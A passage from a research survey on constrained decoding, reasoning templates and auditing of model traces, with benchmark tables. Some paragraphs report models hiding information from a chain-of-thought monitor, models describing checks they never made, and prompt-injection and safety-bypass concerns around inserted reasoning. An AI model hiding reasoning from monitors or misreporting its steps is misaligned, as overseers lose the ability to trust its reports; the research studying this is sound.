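| Shuffled Objects | 27.0 | 39.0 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| DDXPlus | 12.0 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 50.1 |

The largest gain, 27 points for Gemma on DDXPlus, comes mostly from how the answers were extracted. Claude, which extracted them, sometimes wrapped the diagnosis in a sentence, and the scoring program then marked it wrong. Llama's reported score was 12%, but 49.1% of its extracted answers contained the right diagnosis. Because the prose scores were too low, Tam and colleagues' evidence that JSON improved diagnosis is also weaker.

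The switch can also come too early. Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.0% on GSM8K with this method, compared with 73.8% when it answered in prose and a larger model extracted the result. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to braces that small models write in the middle of a calculation, which trigger the switch and force an answer before the reasoning is complete. Using only the end-of-text token as the trigger avoids this, but the program then needs a token limit to force the switch if the model never stops reasoning.

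### Writing a draft and then the form

Draft-conditioned constrained decoding, which Reddy and colleagues proposed in March 2026, separates the two stages completely. In the first call, the model writes a draft without constraints. In the second, it receives the question and the draft, and fills in the required structure under a mask.

The program can also generate several drafts and fill in a form from each. For each form, it adds up the logarithm of the allowed probability at every masked step. It keeps the form with the highest total, which is the one the mask distorted least.

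Reddy and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For mathematics, the form was a JSON object with a list of steps followed by an answer. An output counted as correct only if it was also valid:

| Model size | GSM8K: masked from the start | GSM8K: draft first | MATH-500: masked from the start | MATH-500: draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
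| 1.5B | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3B | 73.2 | 84.5 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 80.9 | 83.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

The gains are large, especially for the smallest models. But the main results include no comparison with free chain-of-thought, because even the unmasked baselines were prompted for structured output. The results therefore show that a draft recovers accuracy, but they don't show whether some accuracy is still lost.

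One objection is that the draft simply gives the model more computation. Reddy and colleagues' experiments with majority voting largely answer it. Averaged over their models, masked decoding rose from 64% to 73% on GSM8K when the program took the most common of 13 answers. A single draft followed by a single form scored 78%. (They say that their method benefits more from extra samples, but voting over 13 drafts raised its score by only 5 points, to 83%.)

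The second stage can use a smaller model because it mainly rewrites the draft. A 7B model that wrote the draft and a 1.5B model that filled in the template together reached about 91% on GSM8K, compared with 86% for a 14B model constrained by token masking from the start.

### Costs and guarantees

The three designs differ in what they cost and in which part of the output they control:

| Design | Model calls | Text beyond the free reasoning | What the mask controls |
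|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE | 1 | About 11 tokens on GSM-Symbolic, 61 to 376 on FOLIO | Each stretch between delimiters |
| One switch | 1 | Usually 10 to 20 tokens | One object at the end |
| Draft, then form | 2 | The whole form | The whole second output |

The extra 10 to 20 tokens are for an object with one field. A form with five lines would take more.

With CRANE or a single switch, the mask starts only if the model writes the delimiter or trigger. In all three designs, the output is incomplete if the model reaches its token limit before finishing. Reddy and colleagues point out that when software needs structure from the first token, as in a function call, designs like CRANE reduce to ordinary masking. A program can avoid this by removing the reasoning before passing on the result. Reddy and colleagues' own design doesn't have this problem because the draft is never part of the output.

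CRANE needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide. If the reasoning is instead drafted in a separate call, any model can write the draft, and the second call needs only a service that enforces a schema.

### When the form comes after the decision

These designs work well for someone who wants only a readable answer. A reasoning template is also meant to make the model take certain steps before it answers. Suppose the hospital's patient has a heart rate of 84. In its free draft, the model gives one point for temperature and one for breathing, skips the heart-rate rule and concludes that the score is 2. The program then adds the five-line template, and the model fills it in correctly, including the line "Check of rule 2: 84 is not above 90, no".

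Every line is true, and the form is identical to one the model filled in without a draft. But the model had already produced the score of 2 in its draft, and it wrote the heart rate check only because the form had a line for it. A reader would wrongly conclude that the check came before the score.

Without a draft, the model samples the total from p(total | x, C), where x is the prompt and C is the completed checks. With a draft D, it samples from p(total | x, D, C), and D already contains a score. If the model copies that score, the checks have no effect on the total.

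The consequences are worse for a patient with a heart rate of 95, because the correct score is 3 and the same draft would still give 2. When the model fills in the form, it may write "95 is above 90, yes" but still copy the total of 2, an error that a program can catch by counting the three positive checks. The model may instead write a total of 3, correcting the draft's mistake. Or it may leave the heart-rate rule out of the form, repeating the draft's omission.

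A developer could force the total to equal the number of positive checks. The form would then determine the score, and the developer would regain some control. But the score would again depend on how well the model reasons inside the template, which delayed formatting was meant to avoid. The draft might still help by giving the model a first attempt to consult. None of the three studies measures how often the later steps change the answer.

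CRANE is a partial exception, because the model reads its earlier masked expressions as it continues to reason. If the model put each rule check between delimiters, those checks could affect the score. The model still chooses which expressions to write and when, so it could leave out the heart rate.

Forms don't always match the reasoning before them, even when they contain only an answer. Nguyen and colleagues show a GSM8K solution that concludes "$52,500", followed by a form with the answer "52". In another, the reasoning ends with 0 but the form contains 30. The reasoning was wrong in both cases, but someone who saw only the forms would have been misled about what the model had concluded.

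Even without a template, a model can report a check that it never made. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classifies 697 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 47 of them, the model described a check without doing it, and in another 57 it settled on an answer and then endorsed it. A template that requires a line for each check gives the model another place to report one it didn't make. Developers who apply the template after the reasoning should therefore store the draft along with the completed form, although they then have to audit the free text that the template was supposed to replace.

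### Reasoning models already write a draft

Reasoning models write private reasoning before their visible reply, so a template in the reply always comes after a draft, even if the designer never intended to delay the format. If the model has worked out the patient's score in private, stop-and-go filling can still guarantee five lines in the right order, but those lines are a report on reasoning that the template didn't control.

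A developer can turn private reasoning off in some models, as Verma did for the masking tests, but this usually lowers accuracy on hard problems. The alternative is to control the private reasoning, either by instructing the model or by inserting text.

Reasoning models tested in 2025 usually failed to follow instructions about the form of their private reasoning. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with an instruction about form, such as a word limit, a language or JSON. The models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time when it applied to the visible reply, but only 15.6% of the time when it applied to the private reasoning. None of them produced private reasoning in JSON, although GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its visible replies. Further training on examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's overall compliance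 only from 11% to 27%.

Most models often failed to start their reasoning with even one prescribed sentence. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes a test in which models had to begin their private reasoning with "I am a large language model." Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so on more than half of 198 science questions. Some of the others put the sentence in their visible reply instead.

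Larger commercial models did no better in early 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reports tests of 13 models on instructions such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer, and it fell more than tenfold in one small open model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, who did this research with OpenAI, note that newer Claude models comply less than older ones. One of the researchers suspects that more reinforcement learning is part of the reason.

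The March figures are out of date for at least one leading model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra controls its private reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site Forkast reports the figures from Astra's system card as 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. But the published examples of these instructions concern surface features such as letter case, so we can't tell from them whether Astra would check three rules in a set order before adding up the score.

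OpenAI regards a model's control over its private reasoning as a safety problem, because the model can use it to hide things from a monitor. It found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its private reasoning. With better control, template designers would get the steps they prescribe more easily, but the resulting trace would be less reliable evidence of how the model reached its answer.

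### Writing into the private reasoning

Inserting text doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a program that scans the model's private reasoning for a chosen string, such as the marker that opens the reasoning, and adds a sentence at that point. The main experiments used three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and some tests also used QwQ-32B.

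For IFEval, a test of about 500 prompts with checkable instructions, the program turned each instruction into a first-person reminder, such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." Inserting these reminders raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 points across the four models. Putting a reminder in the prompt instead had much of the same effect, and for the 32B model insertion was only 1.9 points better.

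The gains were larger on SEP, which tests whether a model ignores stray instructions inside the data it is processing. The inserted sentence told the model to follow instructions in the task and ignore any in the data. The 32B model's success rate rose from 34.8% to 50.2%, and from 46.2% to 66.4% when the prompt also contained a reminder. Performance on the main task hardly changed.

On the safety test XSTest, the program inserted the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." The three distilled models had refused fewer than 20% of harmful requests without it, and adding it raised their refusal rates by more than 40 percentage points. The share of harmless requests answered fell by less than 2 points for the two larger models and by more for the smallest. On SORRY-Bench, a broader safety test, the 32B model refused about 87% of harmful requests when the program combined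 the insertion with a safety prompt, nearly 20 points more than with the prompt alone.

On XSTest, insertion worked best at the start of the private reasoning and less well in the middle or at the end, possibly because a model is harder to redirect once it has reasoned for a while. This is a concern for templates, which need to insert text throughout. The experiments also measured obedience and safety, and did not test whether a model solves harder problems when a program dictates its steps. The gains are weak evidence about a template with a line for every rule, because a single opening sentence leaves nearly all the reasoning free.

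The other obstacle is that developers generally need an open model they can run themselves to insert a template into private reasoning. *Thinking Intervention* notes that most providers of closed models didn't let users write into the private reasoning in 2025, and warns that allowing it could help attackers get around safety training. In October of that year, Kwon and colleagues had to leave out Claude and OpenAI's o-series because their interfaces didn't even return the full reasoning traces.

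## Does a template make outputs more predictable?

Enforcing a template makes an output's layout predictable, but not its answer. For the hospital's patient score, "predictable" could mean that every output has the same five lines with the total at the end, that the model always checks all three rules before adding up the points, or that the same note always gets the same score.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues noted that the form of free chain-of-thought changes from one question to the next. Inserting the template text or using a well-built mask guarantees that the five lines appear in order, unless the model runs out of tokens. But enforcing the template doesn't guarantee that the model actually does each check, or that the score stays the same.

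One way to measure whether answers repeat is the chance that two independent runs agree, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible answers:

A = Σₐ p(a)².

In the earlier example, masking raised the probability of a total of 2 from 0.60 to 0.75 and the probability of a total of 3 from 0.20 to 0.25. Two masked runs therefore agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, compared with at most 0.44 without the mask. But runs can agree on a wrong answer. In the two-branch example, masking produced output A 90% of the time, so two runs would agree with probability 0.82 even if A were wrong.

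### Running the same item again

Developers often try to remove variation with greedy decoding, which sets the temperature (the randomness of sampling) to zero. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested this by having models run each data analysis ten times. Nearly all configurations had a high rate of valid outputs, but results could still differ between runs at temperature zero. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026; not the Lee of *The Format Tax*) found the same problem with masked outputs. The accuracy of small models changed with the server's random seed, because the seed affected how the program broke ties between tokens.

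A model's answers can vary a lot even when it fills in the same form each time. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek filled in a 44-question reporting form about the same scientific paper eight times. The average similarity between two runs' answers was 0.664, where 1 means identical. It was 0.750 for descriptive questions, such as which data the paper used, and lower for open-ended ones. A template designer can therefore expect more consistent answers in gaps that ask for facts in the source than in those that ask for a judgement. The experiment had no free-form condition, so we can't tell whether the form reduced the variation.

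*CAST* (2026) gives more direct evidence for prescribing steps. Its method makes the model settle on intermediate results, such as the subject area and a set of topics, before it summarises or tags a text. The outputs varied less between runs than those of any method it was compared with, and their quality was as good or better. This is probably because the later text depends on the intermediate results, so it can vary less. However, summarising and tagging are quite different from solving problems that need a chain of reasoning.

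*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) measures how frontier models' structured analyses of customer feedback vary between runs. It points out that such tasks often have no single correct answer. When a task does have one, a model can give consistent answers that are wrong. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models had to select the genes that passed a statistical threshold. Their answers were almost identical from run to run, but some shared no genes with the reference analysis.

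### Changing the wording of the prompt

A predictable system should also give the same answer when a developer rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Thinking Before Constraining* with nine wordings of the Last Letter task. In free text, Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across the wordings. When a mask forced the model to reason and answer in JSON, the average fell to 71.6% and the standard deviation rose to 28 points. A spread that large means the model must have scored below 50% on at least one wording, although nearly all its outputs were valid JSON.

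The prompts in that experiment asked for plain text while the mask forced JSON. Nguyen and colleagues reprinted the figures in October 2026 alongside new runs in which the prompt and the mask agreed. The table gives average accuracy and standard deviation:

| Model | Free text | Masked JSON, prompt asks for plain text | Masked JSON, prompt asks for JSON | Free reasoning, then masked JSON answer |
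|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.6 ± 21.9 | 45.4 ± 19.1 | 9.8 ± 1.1 | 65.2 ± 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1 ± 26.2 | 41.9 ± 21.6 | 56.7 ± 5.5 | 59.6 ± 7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 ± 17.4 | 78.4 ± 7.9 | 79.6 ± 2.8 | 76.4 ± 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.6 ± 1.6 | 71.6 ± 28 | 87.3 ± 0.9 | 88.8 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.9 ± 1.2 | 77 ± 27 | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 92.8 ± 0.9 |

With a matching prompt, the standard deviation for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 28 points to 0.9, which suggests that the conflict between prompt and mask caused most of the instability. The comparison is not quite fair, because the matching JSON prompts used three wordings that varied only the task description, while the other columns used nine that also varied the format instructions. But free reasoning followed by a masked answer was also stable for the two Qwen3.5 models across all nine wordings.

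Free text was not always more stable. Qwen3-4B's free-text scores varied by 26 points, mainly because the scoring program looked for a set phrase and found it in only 53% of the outputs. When a larger model extracted the answers from the same texts, the score was 57.5 ± 7.5. A template solves this problem by fixing where the answer appears, but scores can still be consistently low. Qwen3-1.7B's score with matching JSON prompts hardly varied but was below 10%.

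### When validity rises and accuracy falls

Valid-but-wrong outputs are a particular risk with very small models, which developers run on phones and laptops. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and SmolLM2-1.7B on 1,000 simple synthetic problems. Five output modes gave 15,000 generations in total. The most relevant comparison is between asking for JSON in the prompt and masking for a JSON object that contains only the answer:

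| Share of outputs | JSON requested | JSON masked |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in any layout | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in valid JSON | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The share of valid outputs that were correct fell from about one in five without the mask to one in nine with it. The mask removed every visible failure, so a developer who monitored only validity would have seen a large improvement.

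Scoring explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the theorem that masking can't lower the chance of an allowed answer. Under the theorem, an answer counts as correct only if it is in the required format. By that measure, accuracy fell by one point, which could be chance. Most of the other answers lost under masking had been correct but in malformed JSON. On two-step arithmetic, for example, the unmasked models gave the right answer 32.2% of the time but put it in valid JSON only 3.3% of the time. The masked models scored 5.3%.

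Scoring doesn't explain all of the mask's effect on accuracy. When the models had to track objects through a series of swaps, 98.7% of outputs were valid without the mask, yet masking lowered accuracy from 29.0% to 16.5%. The effect also depended on the model. SmolLM2 became more accurate with the mask, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 20 points by the looser measure and 12.6 by the stricter one. In a separate test, the larger Qwen2.5-3B lost 15.3 points.

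Ray also compared several schemas on four small models, giving each model 100 problems per schema. Accuracy was 26.8% when the mask allowed only an answer, 36.5% when the schema included a short rationale, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before the program imposed the format. These results agree with the earlier evidence that a structure should leave room for reasoning.

### The wrong meeting lengths

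Ray's calendar test conflicts more sharply with the theorem. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into JSON objects with a date, a time, a duration and other fields. All the outputs were valid with and without the mask, but masking lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 wrong outputs with the mask, 102 had only the duration wrong, and the other two also had the wrong topic. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

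A mask that removes only invalid outputs couldn't have caused this, so something else must have differed between the two conditions. If practically all of the model's free outputs are valid, such a mask removes almost no probability, and accuracy should stay near 91.5%.

The mask may have excluded some valid objects, which would break the theorem's condition that the right answer remains available in the form the model would use. For example, JSON allows fields in any order, but many masking tools enforce the schema's order. Here the schema puts the duration after the date and time, but the request mentions it first, and without the mask the model may have followed the request's order. The mask may also have handled token boundaries poorly, but a mask that only kept the number from ending correctly wouldn't turn 30 into 180, because the first digit is already wrong.

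The prompts may also have differed. The prompt Ray prints doesn't name the JSON fields, yet the unmasked model produced all six required names every time. This would be surprising for such a small model unless it was also given the schema. The paper gives neither the sampling settings nor a cause for the wrong durations. It repeats the main test, but not the calendar test, on a second inference engine, where both Qwen models gave similar results. A third calendar condition, with delayed formatting, also scored 91.5%, but it only reformatted the unmasked answers, so it isn't independent evidence.

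To narrow down the cause, a program could check, token by token, whether the mask would have allowed the 183 correct unmasked outputs. If the mask rejected many of them, it would be the cause. If it accepted them all, the prompt or the sampling settings would be more likely causes.

Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence about masking in general, but it is good evidence that a validity check can miss a serious failure. Ray recommends separately reporting the share of outputs that are valid but wrong. A mask that allowed only numbers from the request could also have prevented the error in the Leo example, because it would have ruled out 180.

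### Repaired formatting or better decisions

A mask can raise accuracy by making a decision readable or by changing the decision. Lee separated the two effects in tests where a model chose one of ten tools or answered "None" if no tool was suitable. A mask that allows only these eleven answers also stops the model from explaining itself, so comparing masked with free generation tests both changes at once. Lee therefore added a condition without a mask in which the program stopped the model at the end of the first line.

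The experiment used 200 requests that needed a tool and 200 that didn't, in English and Korean, with five seeds at temperature zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and language | Request | Free | One line | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | No tool needed | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| | Tool needed | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Korean | No tool needed | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
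| | Tool needed | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, English | No tool needed | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 |
| | Tool needed | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | No tool needed | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| | Tool needed | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, English | No tool needed | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 |
| | Tool needed | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Korean | No tool needed | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| | Tool needed | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |

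The smallest model's results in Korean show why the middle condition matters. When no tool was needed, stopping after one line lowered the score by 20 points, and the mask restored 19.5 of them. The first and last conditions differ by only half a point, so comparing them alone would have missed both changes.

The mask turned 698 answers that were wrong in the one-line condition into a correct "None". In 545 of these cases, the original output contained no readable answer. None of them were correct decisions that lost the point only because of the scoring rule. Lee concludes that the mask repairs outputs without improving judgement. That describes most of the cases, but the other 153 original outputs contained a readable wrong answer, so the mask did change some decisions for the better.

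The mask changed more of these answers for the worse than for the better. The accuracies in the table imply that it turned nearly 1,200 correct "None" answers into wrong ones. Compared with free generation, masked models chose the right tool more often in all six cases but correctly declined to choose one less often in five of them. On requests that needed no tool, the two smaller models named one 17 to 24 percentage points more often with the mask, and all of these mistaken calls were valid outputs.

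The exact percentages may not carry over to deployed systems. Lee gave the models raw text to continue instead of using their normal chat format, and the two larger models declined more accurately in the chat format. The benchmark also always lists the right tool first, but this can't explain the differences between conditions that share a prompt.

### Questions that recur

Templates have a clearer advantage when the same kind of question recurs. In *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025) used them to translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Their templates are earlier queries with the names and numbers removed, so they prescribe the structure of the answer, not the reasoning behind it.

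For each stored query, a language model writes several differently worded questions that the query could answer. When a user asks a new question, the system finds the most similar stored question and takes its template. A small model trained for this purpose then compares the new question with all of that template's stored questions and decides by majority vote whether the template fits. If it does, the program inserts the fixed SQL and masks the language model's output in the gaps so that it can write only a number or a piece of text there. Otherwise, the language model writes the whole query freely, usually with a few worked examples in the prompt.

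The table gives the percentage of correct results on questions from the BIRD benchmark for which a suitable template existed:

| Model | Worked examples only | Template in the prompt | Template enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-1B | 50.7 | 54.6 | 86.9 |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 63.0 | 74.9 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 84.2 | 89.2 |
| XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-14B | 79.9 | 90.4 | 88.1 |

Accuracy depended much less on the model when templates were enforced. Across all eight models, it ranged from 86.4% to 89.5% with enforcement, compared with 54.6% to 90.4% when the template was only in the prompt. Only XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-14B did better without enforcement, possibly because it could ignore a template the system had wrongly chosen.

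Templates suit recurring questions because someone has already worked out most of the answer. A stored query that an expert has checked comes close to the ideal constraint, which allows only correct solutions. Jivani and colleagues examined the questions that staff at a large bank had sent to its database administrators, and estimated that more than half would have matched an earlier query.

The main accuracy test favoured the method because a language model created the stored queries by changing the values in the test queries and rewording the questions. When the templates came from other real benchmark questions, Llama-3.1-8B's gain over worked examples fell from 15 points to 5.5, in a test of only 73 questions.

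Enforcing the wrong template guarantees a wrong query. The system picked the right template for 92% of the BIRD questions that had one and correctly rejected all templates for 89% of those that didn't. Accuracy on the questions without a template fell by 3 to 7 points. If Llama gains 15 points on matched questions, as in the main test, the gains offset the losses when between a sixth and a third of all questions recur.

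Even with the right template, the model can put the wrong value in a gap. One question was about account 3 and an amount of 3,539, and the model wrote 3,539 in both gaps. The query followed its template and would have run without an error, but on the wrong account.

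## Can filled templates be audited?

To audit a trace, a program or a person checks that the model took the prescribed steps. In a medical test by Leng and colleagues, traces that did not have one check for each rule were right less than half as often as the others. But a trace can pass every audit and still be wrong, and even a flawless one may not show how the model reached its answer.

For the patient score, a program could run two audits:

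```
rules  ← the entries after "Rules found:"
checks ← the lines that start with "Check of rule"
audit 1: is the number of checks equal to the number of rules?
audit 2: is the total equal to the number of checks that end in "yes"?
```

Suppose the model lists all three rules, checks temperature and breathing, skips heart rate, and gives a total of 2. This output fails Audit 1. It passes Audit 2 because the total matches the two positive checks, and it would still pass if the heart rate were 95, which would make the total wrong.

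Audit 1 is useful only when the model decides which check lines to write. If a program inserts one line for every listed rule, the two counts always match, so the audit detects nothing. The designer then has to audit the content of the gaps, which is harder.

### Program Trace Prompting

Leng and colleagues built on Program Trace Prompting, a format that Cohen and Cohen introduced in 2024. The prompt looks like the documentation of a Python program. It names each kind of step, describes its inputs and outputs, and shows records of the "program" solving a few examples, but it contains no runnable code. To judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the model might write a call to a step named `sport_for`, with a player's name as input and the player's sport as output.

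On 23 varied tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, Claude Sonnet 3 scored 86.4% with this format and 85.5% with free chain-of-thought. The format was significantly better on three tasks and significantly worse on two. Many smaller models did worse with it.

Because the steps had names, Cohen and Cohen could look for the error in each wrong trace. In 78% of these traces, a particular step had a clearly wrong output. In the other 22%, they found no clearly wrong step, and usually the model had copied a value from the wrong place. An audit that examines steps one at a time would miss these errors.

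They also tested whether a step depends only on its stated inputs. One step compares two sports, so they removed the first sport from its inputs, which should have made the comparison impossible. Accuracy instead rose from 97.4% to 98.4%, because the model could still read the missing sport elsewhere in the trace. They then ran the step separately, with only its stated input, and put the result back into the trace. The new result matched the old one only 56.8% of the time, yet accuracy was again 97.4%, because the model often added a second, correct comparison. The inputs listed in a trace are not a reliable record of what the model used. However, this case was artificial, and 22 of 25 steps from ordinary language tasks showed no significant sign of the problem.

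### A model trained to write auditable traces

Leng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write such traces without examples in the prompt. They first fine-tuned it on traces that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 had written for BIG-Bench Hard, mathematics and medical calculation. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the format. For comparison, they trained the same base model in the same two stages on free chain-of-thought. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

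| Benchmark | Free chain-of-thought | Named steps |
|---|---|---|
| Medical formulas | 75.9 | 83.6 |
| Medical rules | 38.4 | 43.2 |
| GSM8K | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| MATH-500 | 77.0 | 75.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.1 | 12.4 |
| GPQA | 38.4 | 34.3 |
| MedQA | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 53.1 | 51.7 |
| PubMedQA | 71.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 59.1 | 59.9 |

The small overall lead comes from the two medical calculation tasks, which were both part of the training. On the other eight benchmarks, free chain-of-thought averages 59.5% and the named steps 59.0%. The 4-point loss on GPQA is about eight questions.

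The training data also differed in more than format. For mathematics and medical calculation, the free-form model learned from the datasets' own solutions, while the other model learned from Claude's traces, which may have been better examples. On average, named steps probably reduced this 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy little, if at all.

### What the structural audits found

The medical tasks come from a cleaned version of MedCalc-Bench, and the prompt includes the rules or formula for each question. Leng and colleagues wrote their audits by hand after studying the training examples. These are the main results for their trained model:

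| Task | Audit | Traces that failed | Correct if failed | Correct if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One value extracted per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Rules | One check per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | Points added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | Result in the right layout | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Formulas | Arithmetic exactly correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

All three differences for the rules are statistically significant. They don't prove that a skipped check caused the wrong answer, because a long list of rules could make both skipped checks and wrong answers more likely. Someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust doesn't need to know the cause.

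The bigger limitation is that the audits miss many errors. About 57% of the answers on medical rules were wrong. Based on the table's figures, the audit for one check per rule caught only about a fifth of these, and more than half of the traces that passed it still ended in a wrong answer. Leng and colleagues compare audits to software unit tests, which also detect only the faults someone thought to test for.

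The failure rate of a structural audit is a poor way to compare models, because a model can write every required step and still carry the steps out wrongly. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weaker model, wrote the same format from examples in its prompt, only 1.6% of its traces failed the audit for one check per rule, but just 31.1% of its answers were correct. Most of its traces were therefore valid-but-wrong outputs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 skipped checks in 15.8% of its traces, yet 38.7% of its answers were correct.

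### Why inexact arithmetic didn't lower accuracy

On formulas, 49% of the traces failed the arithmetic audit, but their answers were right as often as those of the other traces. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation than the model ignoring its own calculations.

The audit required simplification to leave the expression's value exactly unchanged, while the answer only had to be close to the target. Leng and colleagues kept the original benchmark's scoring, which allows an error of 5% either way, according to *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026). For example, the body mass index of someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall is 22.857142…, so a model that writes 22.86 fails the audit but gets the answer right.

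Rounding may account for nearly all the failures, or some may be real mistakes that were too small to matter. A badly wrong calculation followed by a correct answer would be evidence that the answer didn't come from the calculation, but the audit doesn't separate such cases from rounding. The 49% figure is therefore almost no evidence about faithfulness. Recording the size of each discrepancy would be more informative. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) evaluates MedCalc-Bench more strictly, checking the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the answer in turn, with a tolerance that depends on the number of decimal places in the answer.

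How the benchmark grades answers may also help explain why the audits worked better on rules. According to *MEDIC* (2024), it requires an exact match for whole-number scores, so one missed point makes the answer wrong.

A tolerance can also hide a step that the model actually left out. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests calculations of radiation dose, introduced known errors and counted how often a grader that reads only the final number would reject the result. In one type of calibration, the grader never rejected a result that lacked a required correction for polarity or for the measuring instrument, because the effect was smaller than the tolerance. An audit of the steps could have found both omissions.

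### Unusual sequences of steps

Structural audits require someone to write a test for each task. Leng and colleagues also tried typicality audits, which a program can learn from the traces alone, without the correct answers. The program reduces each trace to the names of its steps, such as "rules, check, check, check, total", and fits a simple statistical model to many such sequences. It then flags the traces whose sequences are least probable.

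On formulas, answers were right 72% of the time in the third of traces that one of these models scored as least typical, and 97% of the time in the third it scored as most typical. On rules, the corresponding figures were 32% and 57%, using a model based only on how often each step name appears.

Trace length may explain part of this. Each additional step lowers the probability of a sequence, so the program will tend to flag long traces unless it corrects for length. Long traces often belong to questions with many rules, which are harder anyway.

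The method also relies on the model usually being right. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 on medical rules, the more typical traces were less accurate, although the difference wasn't significant. When a model gets most of its answers wrong, a typical trace may contain a common mistake.

Leng and colleagues then used the audit to decide which questions the model should answer again. This selective method, with up to five attempts per question and a majority vote, scored 46.8% on half of the rules test, compared with 45.3% when every question got five attempts. It used 55% as many attempts. A single greedy answer scored 44.2%, and the researchers don't regard the selective method's gain over that as significant. They suspect that the model couldn't solve many of the flagged questions however often it tried.

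### Checking steps with a logic solver

A program can check a step's content if the step includes its premises. *VeryTrace* (2026) labels steps by type, such as calculation or deduction, so that a program can run the calculations and audit the deductions separately. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step while the model is still reasoning.

Their prompt requires three parts in every step: the premises, an explanation that supplies any unstated background knowledge, and a new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the step into formal logic. The Z3 solver then searches for a case in which the premises and explanation are true but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows. For the patient score, "the score is 2" doesn't follow from two positive checks and the definition of the score, because the third rule might add a point. The solver would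 reject that step even if nobody had written an audit for skipped rules.

In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the premises agree with the question. When a step scores too low, the model that wrote it gets a short explanation of the fault and tries again. After two failed attempts, the program accepts the better version so that the reasoning can continue.

Hu and colleagues tested seven small or cheap models on eight reasoning benchmarks. "Fully verified" in the table means that the answer was correct and every step passed:

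| Model | Correct, no checks | Correct, LogicTrack | Fully verified, no checks | Fully verified, LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% | 81.1% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% | 70.4% | 26.1% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 56.8% | 9.2% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.6% | 52.8% | 18.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 70.6% | 16.3% | 35.5% |
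| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.0% | 75.1% | 23.8% | 41.4% |

The share of verified traces was bound to rise, because the search keeps steps that pass the same test later used to measure success. The gain in accuracy is more meaningful, but most of it may come from a second attempt with feedback, since two quite different checks helped almost equally. On a set of tax-law questions, GPT-4o-mini gained 12.9 points when only the solver triggered retries and 10.7 when only the premise check did.

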